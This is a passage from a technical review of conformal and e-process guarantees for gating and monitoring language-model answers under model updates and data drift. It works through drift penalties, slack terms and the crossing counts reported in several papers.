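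In the earlier example with exponential scores, an update raised the mean score of right answers from 1 to 1.5, which gives a total variation distance of 0.148 between the two distributions. Suppose the update happened 100 questions ago and the operator calibrates on the last 1,000 scores with equal weights. The penalty is then 2 · 0.9 · 0.148 ≈ 0.27, so at α = 0.10 the bound guarantees only an error rate of at most 37%, while the true rate would be about 20%. The penalty falls to 0.148 with a window of 200 scores and to zero with 100, but the threshold is then computed from very few scores.

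This version of the bound holds for a fixed level α and for scores that are independent given the prompts. If the model trains on its own stream, the scores are no longer independent, because an error on one question changes the scores on later ones. The theorem of Barber and colleagues still applies, but its penalty then compares the whole sequence of scores with a swapped sequence, which is even harder to evaluate.

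Nobody observes the total variation distances, so Opoku and Banahene add a smoothness condition. If two prompts lie a distance x apart in the embedding space, their score distributions may differ by at most Λx. The penalty is then at most 2ΛD, where D is the weighted average distance between the current prompt and the past ones. On the toxicity prompts D was about 1.36, measured before the method shifts weight towards recent prompts, so Λ would have to be below 0.018 to keep the penalty below five points. The operator can compute D but not Λ, which the method never estimates. Opoku and Banahene therefore say that the bound describes how the penalty scales and is not a computable certificate.

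They tested whether a rising D could warn of errors even without Λ, and concluded that D measures how unfamiliar a prompt is and should not be used as an alarm. On MMLU, the tenth of steps with the largest D had an error rate 2.4 points higher than the rest, but on the toxicity prompts it was 4.4 points lower. D also barely changed when the stream moved to a block of prompts with a different toxicity, going from 1.354 just before the change to 1.362 just after.

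Giving more weight to similar prompts can reduce the drift penalty, but it also reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. On the toxicity prompts, a kernel four times narrower cut it from 727 to 67. For the online rule, Opoku and Banahene prove a bound on the current risk that has a separate sampling term. At 95% confidence, this drop in sample size would raise that term from about 0.09 to 0.26. The bound also starts from the rule's current working level rather than α, so it becomes weaker whenever the rule has raised that level after a run of easy questions.

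### A change in the model plus a change in the data

For a stale threshold, Shihab and colleagues separate the two causes of drift. If the operator keeps the threshold from the old version, then

(1 − α) − coverage now ≤ f · L · d(old weights, new weights) + TV(old questions, new questions).

Here d is a distance between the two sets of weights, L is the most any score can change per unit of that distance, and f is the highest density of the old scores around the threshold. The update can push at most a fraction f · L · d of the right answers across the threshold.

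Suppose an update moves every score by at most 0.5. In the exponential example, the density within 0.5 of the threshold is at most 0.165, so the model term is 0.082, or 8.2 percentage points. In the worst case, where every score rises by the full 0.5, coverage falls by 6.5 points, so the bound is reasonably tight when an update moves all scores by similar amounts.

Language models are unlikely to satisfy this condition with a small L. The score is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it has no upper limit. If an update lowers the probability of a single right answer from 1% to 0.0001%, its score rises by 9.2, and L must be large enough to allow for that increase. The bound in the exponential example then exceeds 100%, even though one question barely affects coverage.

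The data term has a similar weakness over long periods. Shihab and colleagues bound it by adding the changes from one task to the next, each measured as √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive distributions. With a divergence of only 0.001 per week, each week adds 2.2 points, and the sum passes 100% within a year. Changes that cancel each other still count in full. Coverage on MNLI fell to 0.34 and later reached 1.00 with the same threshold, which shows how far such a sum can exceed the net change.

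An operator can measure the distance between two sets of weights but has no practical way to find L. Comparing the old and new score distributions directly would avoid the constants, but it requires labelled examples from both periods, and an operator with labels from the new period can instead measure coverage at the old threshold or replace the threshold. The decomposition is therefore more useful as an explanation than as a certificate.

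### A drift budget for released answers

For the selective risk so far, Khosravi and Huo put the drift and sampling terms into one inequality. If N is the number of released answers, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, at all times at once,

selective risk so far ≤ α + b̄ + c₁ · √(h/N) + c₂ · h/N, where h = ln(1/δ) + ln ln(eN + e).

The drift budget b̄ is an average over the released answers. If 2,000 answers came from a period with a budget of zero and 1,000 from a period with a budget of 0.03, b̄ is 0.01. The sampling part depends on N, not on the number of questions, so withholding answers does not tighten it.

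The theorem leaves the constants c₁ and c₂ unspecified. The next table sets both to 1 as an assumption and compares the result with a direct calculation that follows the proof. Both columns use δ = 0.05, so the guarantee holds with 90% probability.

| Released answers | Sampling part if c₁ = c₂ = 1 | Sampling part from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.264 | 0.189 |
| 1,000 | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.021 |

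So even without drift, the theorem guarantees the hospital with a 5% limit only that its observed error rate will be at most 11.2% after 1,000 released answers. Reducing the sampling part to one percentage point takes about 45,000 released answers. The proof allows for the largest possible variance, so one that used the smaller variance of an error rate near 5% could probably cut both the sampling part and the number of answers needed by half or more.

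The drift budget for a period is the sum of what Khosravi and Huo call the slack of each round. Slack is the most that the share of correct answers among those released at a threshold near the frontier, the loosest safe threshold, could fall from one round to the next. If that share alternates between 92% and 90%, each fall adds two points to the budget, and the recoveries don't reduce it.

As stated, the theorem also requires that the frontier never move towards stricter thresholds within a period. Under that condition, every threshold in use is safe, apart from the permitted failures, so the budget could be zero and the drift term is unnecessary. The term becomes useful without the condition, because the e-process argument still shows that, with high probability, no threshold is certified before it has been safe at least once in the period. Once a threshold has been safe, its error rate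 can exceed α by at most the sum of the later slacks. The same sampling argument then gives the inequality with that sum as the budget.

A larger budget also delays certification, because the proof subtracts it from the safety margin, and halving the remaining margin quadruples the limit on the average waiting time. In the earlier example, where a threshold releases 60% of answers and 5% of these are wrong, that limit is about 32,000 questions with a budget of zero, although a single wait can be longer. The limit rises to 72,000 with a budget of 0.01 and to 288,000 with a budget of 0.02. A budget of 0.03 leaves no margin, so the proof no longer guarantees a limit.

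### What the measured total of 0.40 means

Khosravi and Huo estimated the slack in the eight-round LoRA run on mathematics problems. The slacks at the frontier's three falls add up to about 0.40, which is coincidentally also the run's nominal level. The falls occurred when the model's overall accuracy dropped from 56% to 43%, from 52% to 40% and from 52% to 48%.

Much of this total could be noise. Suppose the model had not changed, and a threshold near the frontier released half of the answers in each round, with 40% of them wrong. With 50 answers per round, each measured error rate would have a standard error of about seven points. Noise alone would then produce apparent falls between successive rounds that add up to about 0.27 on average. Each round also used different problems, which may have varied in difficulty.

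Khosravi and Huo take the figure as evidence that the total slack stays bounded as training continues. Eight rounds cannot show this, since any sum of eight numbers is finite. At the same pace, the total slack would reach about 2.9 after a year of weekly updates, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Their limit on the frontier's total movement also includes one grid step per round, so with 15 thresholds it would allow the frontier to cross the whole grid within 14 updates, even if the slack were small.

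A slack of 0.40, used as the budget for a single period, would make the inequality almost uninformative, because it would allow a selective risk of 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 before adding the sampling part. Khosravi and Huo set the budget to zero in their experiments and found that this was enough in all the live runs. That is encouraging evidence about the outcomes, but it doesn't test the drift term.

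### Versions that rank answers differently

Rolling conformal prediction avoids some of this slack by comparing only scores from the same version. It still guarantees an error rate of at most 2α however the versions change, and Cheng and colleagues show that this bound gets closer to α if the versions are stable. For independent data, a short argument shows how much stability this takes.

Choose a fixed scoring rule as a reference, for instance the one that the versions approach as training settles. Let ν be the average probability that a version and the reference disagree about which of two right answers has the higher score. The released set misses the new right answer if that answer scores higher in at least a share 1 − α of the comparisons with past answers. For any tolerance t, a miss requires one of two events:

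- The versions disagree with the reference in at least a share t of the comparisons. By Markov's inequality, this has a probability of at most ν/t.
- The new answer scores higher than a share of at least 1 − α − t of the past answers under the reference. By the usual ranking argument, this has a probability of at most α + t.

The sum α + t + ν/t is smallest at t = √ν, which gives

probability of a miss ≤ α + 2√ν.

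If one comparison in 100 disagrees, ν is 0.01 and the stability term, 2√ν, adds 20 percentage points. At α = 0.10 the bound on the miss rate is then 30%, which is worse than the 20% guaranteed without any stability. The stability bound is better only if 2√ν is below α, which at α = 0.10 means ν below 0.0025, or fewer than one disagreement in 400 comparisons. At α = 0.05 the limit is one in 1,600.

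The square root adds a lot of slack because a small amount of disagreement can affect exactly the answers that matter. In the earlier alternating example, every second version reverses the order of the hardest 18% of answers. Only about 1.6% of all comparisons disagree with the original order, but the miss rate rises from 10% to 18%. The bound is loose in this case, since it allows a miss rate of 35%.

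An operator can estimate the disagreement between two saved versions by scoring fresh labelled pairs with both. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.0025 requires about 1,200 independent pairs, or 2,400 labels, with no disagreements. But the operator doesn't know which rule the versions will eventually approach, and a model that keeps receiving new kinds of questions may never approach one. Cheng and colleagues also extend their guarantees to mild drift in the data, which is a separate source of slack.

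### A small error in every bet

Drift can also make an e-process slightly unfair. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly write, test and revise a program. On some tasks the system cannot produce a reliable program, but repeated attempts may still yield one that passes the visible tests. The method compares each test score with a pool of high scores from earlier incorrect programs, converts each comparison into a factor, and multiplies the factors. It releases the program when the product reaches 1/α.

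The pool may become too lenient if later attempts learn to score well without being correct. Suppose each factor is at most M, and the distribution behind it differs from the assumed one by at most ε in total variation. The expected factor is then at most 1 + Mε instead of 1. Dividing the evidence after t steps by (1 + Mε)^t gives a supermartingale again, and Ville's inequality yields

P( false release within T steps ) ≤ α · (1 + Mε)^T.

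With α = 0.05, M = 2 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.051 after ten steps, the number of attempts per task in Cho and Sun's experiments. It rises to about 0.37 after 1,000 steps and reaches 1 after 1,500. This error is tolerable for a program revised ten times, but the bound becomes too loose to rely on for a monitor that runs for months. Cho and Sun also discuss the case M = 1, where the bound grows more slowly. But in that case no factor can exceed 1, so the evidence can never rise above its starting value. A working method therefore needs a larger M.

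The bound can greatly overstate the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the true risk is always 10.1% for the earlier monitor, which has a limit of 10% and a stake of 2. The expected factor is 1.002, as calculated above, so the general formula allows a false alarm within 1,000 answers in up to 37% of runs. But for this constant risk, the wealth raised to the power 0.984 is a fair game, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of an alarm to 5.2%, however long the monitor runs.

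An operator who knows a limit on the excess risk can also avoid the inflation by raising the risk limit used in the bet. Raising it from 10% to 10.1% makes the game unfavourable again and keeps the failure probability at 5%. The promised risk limit is then a tenth of a percentage point higher, and detection is slightly slower.

Detecting so small an ε is difficult. Cho and Sun suggest testing the pool on more incorrect programs to see whether small p-values occur more often than they should. Detecting a discrepancy of 0.001 with 95% confidence would take about 1.8 million such programs, under a standard bound on the error of an empirical distribution. The check can therefore detect a badly chosen pool, but not the slow drift that matters over thousands of steps.

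### Reducing the slack

Shorter periods between restarts leave less time for drift to accumulate. Khosravi and Huo estimate that certifying a threshold again after a restart takes 100 to 400 rounds, during which the gate withholds its answers. For a slack of 0.00002 per question, or two points per 1,000 questions, the trade-off is:

| Length of period (questions) | Drift budget | Share of the period spent recertifying |
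|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.004 | 50% to 100% |
| 500 | 0.010 | 20% to 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 10% to 40% |
| 2,000 | 0.040 | 5% to 20% |

The paper recommends periods of 1,000 to 2,000 rounds when the model or data shift moderately. It suggests shorter periods for aggressive training, but the gate could then be closed most of the time.

Smaller updates reduce the drift per step, but they help only if the total change is also smaller. Halving the size of each update and making twice as many leaves the sum of the changes the same. An operator who slows the training gives up some of the improvement it was meant to produce. A small change in the weights can also change the scores a lot, as the LoRA experiments of Shihab and colleagues showed.

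Limiting changes in the model's decisions is therefore better than limiting changes in its weights. Usama and Qadir's leakage, the share of decisions that differ between two versions of the model, can serve as the drift term for a fixed set of questions. An operator can estimate it without labels. Leakage is still a conservative measure because it also counts decisions that changed from wrong to right.

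Fresh labels replace drift slack with sampling error. If the operator keeps a set of labelled questions out of training and rescores it with each new version of the model, the model term in the decomposition of Shihab and colleagues disappears, and this takes only computing time. The data term remains because the questions are still old, and removing it requires new labels. On the mixed sequence of tasks, Shihab and colleagues found that refitting with 100 examples per task left a coverage loss of 2.9 points, while refitting with 500 left a loss of 0.9 points. Their guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 200 examples, it puts the new threshold's coverage within 9.6 points of the target with 95% probability.

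Checking only some of the answers saves labels but gives the model more time to drift. Khosravi and Huo prove that their evidence stays valid if the operator verifies a random share of answers and gives each checked answer a correspondingly larger weight. In a test on mathematics problems, the first certificate arrived after 70 rounds on average when the verifier checked every answer, and after 705 rounds when it checked one in ten, so both cases took about 70 checks. But with a slack of 0.00002 per question, the allowance for drift during the wait rises from 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points.

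## How often does the running error cross the nominal level?

A safe gate's running error can exceed its limit for a while by chance, so a count of such crossings is hard to interpret without knowing how many to expect from a safe gate. Khosravi and Huo report no violations for Conformal Selective Acting in 740 test streams, but many of those streams could hardly have produced one.

### Three events that look alike

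For a gate that withholds some answers, the running error in this section is the selective risk so far, the share of wrong answers among those released. When people say that such a gate broke its limit α, they can mean any of three events:

- The running error rose above α. This is a crossing.
- The running error rose above α plus the slack in the bound.
- The current risk rose above α, so the version in use now errs too often on fresh questions.

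A bound of the form "running error ≤ α + slack" allows the running error to exceed α by up to the slack. The theorem also allows a small probability that the running error exceeds α + slack. With α = 0.10 and the slack of 6.2 points calculated earlier for 1,000 released answers, the bound is 16.2%, so a running error of 15% is consistent with it. The hospital's contract has no slack, so any running error above α is a breach, even if the model is sound.

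As earlier examples showed, the current risk can rise above α without the running error crossing α, and the running error can stay above α long after a poor model has improved.

### Crossings by chance

Suppose every released answer has a risk of exactly α. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the running error then crosses α infinitely often. In about 93% of streams, it is above α at some point between the 501st and 10,000th released answers.

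A safety margin makes crossings rarer. Let the limit be 10% and suppose the current risk never exceeds 8%. Imagine a gambler whose wealth grows by a factor of 0.10/0.08 = 1.25 after each wrong answer and shrinks by a factor of 0.90/0.92 ≈ 0.978 after each right one. The game is fair at a risk of 8% and unfavourable below it. If the running error is 10% or more after n released answers, the wealth is at least

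(1.25^0.10 · 0.978^0.90)^n ≈ e^(0.00253·n).

A crossing at any time after the first n₀ releases therefore requires a wealth of at least e^(0.00253·n₀). By Ville's inequality, the chance of such a crossing is at most e^(−0.00253·n₀). The last column of the table gives the approximate chance of a crossing when answers are independent and the risk is constant at 8%.

| Released answers ignored at the start | Upper limit on the chance of a crossing | Approximate chance |
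|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 42% |
| 500 | 28% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 2% |

The upper limit also holds for a model that keeps changing, as long as its current risk never exceeds 8%. The length of the ignored period, or warm-up, matters a great deal. With the same gate, ignoring 1,000 answers instead of 100 cuts the number of streams with a crossing to about a twentieth. The margin matters even more. Bringing the upper limit down to 5% requires a warm-up of about 1,180 answers at a risk of 8%, but only 145 at a risk of 5%.

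### The counts for Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo tested their method by replaying answers from finished models on eight benchmarks, fine-tuning models with online LoRA in five live experiments, and arranging benchmark questions in orders meant to be difficult for the method. They ignored the first 500 released answers in the benchmark and live tests.

The benchmark tests used 480 streams, ten for each of 48 combinations of benchmark and limit, with six limits from 5% to 30%. The running error never crossed the limit under Conformal Selective Acting or conformal risk control, but conformal risk control released nothing in 26 combinations. Five other methods, including adaptive conformal inference, a fixed threshold and answering everything, each had crossings in 32 to 34 combinations.

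The next table covers four of the five live experiments and the 16 settings with rearranged questions:

| Method | Live: streams with a crossing (of 80) | Live: share of answers released | Rearranged: streams with a crossing (of 160) | Rearranged: settings with nothing released (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 52–91% | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 0 | 3–17% | 36 | 9 |
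| Learn then Test | 0 | 14–62% | 40 | 10 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 60 | 91–100% | 135 | 0 |
| Fixed threshold | 22 | 66–91% | 136 | 0 |
| Answer everything | 67 | 100% | 160 | 0 |

In these live experiments, conformal risk control and Learn then Test were as safe as Conformal Selective Acting by this measure. The new method's advantage was that it released far more answers. This advantage was small on one benchmark, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, where Learn then Test released 62.0% of answers with 8.1% of them wrong, and Conformal Selective Acting released 64.7% with 10.1% wrong.

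The rearranged questions give better evidence of a difference in safety. Conformal risk control released answers in only seven of the 16 settings, and it failed in 36 of the 70 streams in those settings. Learn then Test failed in 40 of 60 streams, and Conformal Selective Acting failed in none of 70. In one arrangement of the GSM8K mathematics problems, conformal risk control ended with an error rate of 14.6% against a limit of 5%. Its theorem assumes exchangeable questions, so this result doesn't refute it. The label "adversarial" is slightly too broad, because three of the 16 settings used an ordinary random order.

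Adaptive conformal inference looks worse in the table than it would if judged by its marginal risk, the number of wrong answers released per question asked. In the live experiment on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it released 91.4% of answers, and 26.0% of those were wrong. That is 23.8 errors per 100 questions asked, below the limit of 25. The same calculation gives 14.1 errors against a limit of 15 on ARC-Challenge, and 33.6 against 35 on CaseHOLD, a legal benchmark. The method still crossed the limit in every stream of these three experiments because the table uses selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong, which the method doesn't control. A-RCPS, the earlier anytime-valid method, also exceeded the limit on selective risk but not on marginal risk in a test on MedQA. The limit was 20%, its selective risk was 20.6%, and its marginal risk was 12.8%.

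### Streams that could hardly cross

The benchmark streams do not test what happens when a model changes. Khosravi and Huo used answers from finished models, fitted the confidence score once, and ran through each benchmark 30 times in shuffled order. The settings with rearranged questions also used finished models, so they test only changes in the questions.

In 15 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and limit, Conformal Selective Acting released nothing, so its error could not cross the limit. In another 15, the limit was above the model's overall error rate, so answering everything would have kept the error below the limit in the long run. Only the remaining 18 combinations, with 180 streams, really tested the method. Zero crossings in 180 streams is still a good result, although streams that share questions and a model are not independent.

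Repeating the questions also lowers the count. On ARC-Challenge with a limit of 10%, Conformal Selective Acting released about 527 answers in each pass, and 7.8% of them were wrong. If every question were new, the running error of a gate with this risk would cross the limit after the warm-up in roughly 7% of streams. When the questions repeat, a fixed gate's running error returns to exactly 7.8% at the end of every pass. Because the warm-up covers nearly all of the first pass, a later crossing is practically impossible.

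Repeating the questions made crossings certain for the method that answers everything. The frozen model's error rate on ARC-Challenge was 10.0% of 938 questions, which must mean 94 errors, or 10.02%, so the running error ended every pass above the 10% limit. On GSM8K the corresponding figures were 53 errors in 1,055 questions, or 5.02%, against a limit of 5%. In the main comparison, each of these small excesses counts as ten crossings in ten streams, as does the large one on MedQA, where the model erred on 31.5% of questions against a limit of 20%.

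The choice of limits contributed to this. In the main comparison, all eight limits were at or below the model's overall error rate, so answering every question had to fail. Khosravi and Huo say they chose the smallest limit on their list at which at least one of the methods calibrated in advance gave any answers. But on ARC-Challenge and on HEAD-QA, a set of health licensing questions, all three of those methods gave no answers at the chosen limit, so the stated rule can't explain these two choices.

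Khosravi and Huo describe counting crossings of α as stricter than their theorem, which allows for slack. They put the "realized slack" at 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points but don't define the term. With both unspecified constants in the theorem set to 1 and δ = 0.10, the slack at the end of the benchmark streams is between 1.1 and 2.4 points. The reported figures may also be an allowance calculated from the number of released answers, rather than an observed excess. The same formula gives about 10 points after 500 released answers, so the reported range would not apply early in a stream.

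### One training run, shuffled twenty times

The five live experiments did involve changing models. In each round, a model answered 100 new questions and then trained on its correct answers. The experiments ran for between 8 and 40 rounds each and produced 10,300 answers in total. Khosravi and Huo then extended each record to five times its length with shuffled passes over it, and counted 20 shuffles as 20 replications.

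Shuffling mixes answers from early and late versions of the model, which erases the order in which it changed. Suppose that during training, a model gets 25% of its first 1,000 released answers wrong and 10% of the next 4,000. In the true order, the running error after 1,000 releases is 25%, above a limit of 20%. In shuffled order, it stays near the overall rate of 13% and is very unlikely to cross the limit after 500 releases. Shuffling also makes the record close to exchangeable, which suits conformal risk control and Learn then Test. This may explain why both methods did so well here and so badly on the rearranged questions.

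Twenty shuffles of one training run are also much weaker evidence than 20 runs. If we treat the four experiments in the table as independent runs, observing no crossings is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crossing rate of up to 53% per run.

On HEAD-QA, the limit was 30% and the model's overall error rate was 28.5%, so answering every question met the limit on average. The running error still crossed it in 7 of 20 shuffles. A rough calculation for a shuffled record of this length gives about a 40% chance of crossing, or 8 in 20 shuffles, so chance alone can explain the result.

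The warm-up makes some of the zeros even weaker evidence. Conformal risk control released an average of 280 of the 10,000 answers in each MedQA stream (2.8%), fewer than the 500 that the count ignores. A cluster of errors in the first 500 released answers would also breach the hospital's contract without being counted. This made no difference on the MedQA benchmark, where the highest running error was 14.9% with a warm-up of 100 and 12.0% with a warm-up of 1,000, both well below the limit of 20%.

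### Crossings outside the main tables

Khosravi and Huo report 0 violations in 100 live replications, 20 of which come from a fifth experiment, on the MATH collection of competition problems. They say that in this experiment they counted only running errors above α plus slack, whereas in the other 80 replications they counted any above α. The limit was 40%, but the running error of Conformal Selective Acting reached 57.7% in at least one MATH replication after the warm-up, which is a crossing by the standard of the other experiments.

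It is unclear whether 57.7% was within the slack. With δ = 0.10, a direct calculation from the proof gives a slack of about 8 points after 500 released answers, for a bound of 48%. The fixed threshold's running error never rose above 44.4%, yet the same table lists 12 violations in 20 replications for it. It is hard to see how one criterion could produce both counts. A safer summary of the live results is that the method crossed the nominal level in none of the 80 shuffled streams but did cross it in one other experiment.

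Another test on mathematics problems, also with a limit of 40%, varied the share of answers that the verifier checked. Violations appeared here too:

| Share of answers checked | Streams with a violation (of 20) | Average final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 30.7% |
| Half | 3 | 29.1% |
| One in five | 6 | 24.7% |
| One in ten | 6 | 17.8% |

The average error rate at the end fell while the number of violations rose. This can happen because, with fewer checks, the first certificate arrives later, leaving fewer released answers over which bad luck can average out. Khosravi and Huo also simulated streams modelled on eight published checkpoints of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They report that violations in these streams occurred at close to the rate the theory permits, but they don't give the number.

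Few counts of these crossings keep the updates in their true order. Schirmer and colleagues kept that order in their main tests, and the running error crossed the nominal level on two of four image streams. But they chose the streams to include both harmful and harmless changes, so this fraction doesn't estimate how often crossings happen in use.

### Monitors that keep raising alarms

A monitor can raise alarms on a changing model even when no error rate has crossed a limit. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) studies a monitor that tests whether a stream of scores is exchangeable. The monitor ranks each new score against the previous 250 and converts the rank into a p-value, which is small when the score is unusually high. If the scores are exchangeable, small p-values are no more common than large ones, and betting on small ones is a fair game. One of the bets multiplies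 the wealth by 0.5/√p, which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.56 for 0.81. The monitor averages the wealth from 19 such bets, raises an alarm when the average reaches 20, and then starts again from 1.

The scores came from three large forecasting models whose weights stayed frozen while a small adapter corrected their forecasts after every step. Han and Qu used five public data streams, including weather, electricity and road traffic, with up to 52,117 steps each. They tried three versions of the system with three random seeds, for 135 runs on uncorrupted data. If the scores had been exchangeable, we would expect at most about seven of these runs to raise an alarm, by Ville's inequality. All 135 raised alarms, between 18 and 1,340 times each.

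These alarms do not contradict Ville's inequality, because the hypothesis was false from the start. Each forecast covered the next 96 steps, so the correct answers at consecutive steps shared 95 of 96 values, and neighbouring scores were bound to be related. An alarm showed that the order of the scores carried information, but not that the forecasts had become worse.

Han and Qu ran two checks to find the source of the alarms. When they fed the monitor independent random scores, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm, so the monitor was working properly. They then ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, made up of a smooth pattern plus independent noise. All 60 runs raised an alarm, the first within 67 steps. A system that keeps adjusting itself can therefore make its own scores non-exchangeable even when the data don't drift, although the experiment doesn't show which part of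 the system was responsible.

The frequent alarms mattered because the system responded to each one automatically, adapting faster and partly resetting the adapter's estimate of its own uncertainty. On the weather data, a difficult episode triggered alarms every 5 to 10 steps, so the response never subsided. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst step was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two, the error grew out of control in all six runs. Further tests traced this failure to the partial resets and to the unrealistic assumption that the full correct answer arrives at once. When the answers arrived 96 steps late, no run failed, but the errors were still larger than without the monitor.

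Changing the detector did not help. Han and Qu replayed the same p-values through two change detectors designed to limit how often false alarms occur, and both raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold they tried. The useful part of the system was a simple rule, with no statistical guarantee, that limits the influence of extreme errors on the adapter. When they corrupted 5% of the training labels with isolated spikes, the error on one stream rose by 332% without the rule and by 15% with it.

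An operator with a limit on the error rate needs to monitor that rate rather than exchangeability. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, note that existing exchangeability monitors can test only a narrow range of hypotheses, such as certain violations of that assumption. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead proposes tracking the risk itself and signalling when it is in danger of passing the desired level. The method is also meant to keep false alarms rare, because an alarm may stop a production line or block a loan.
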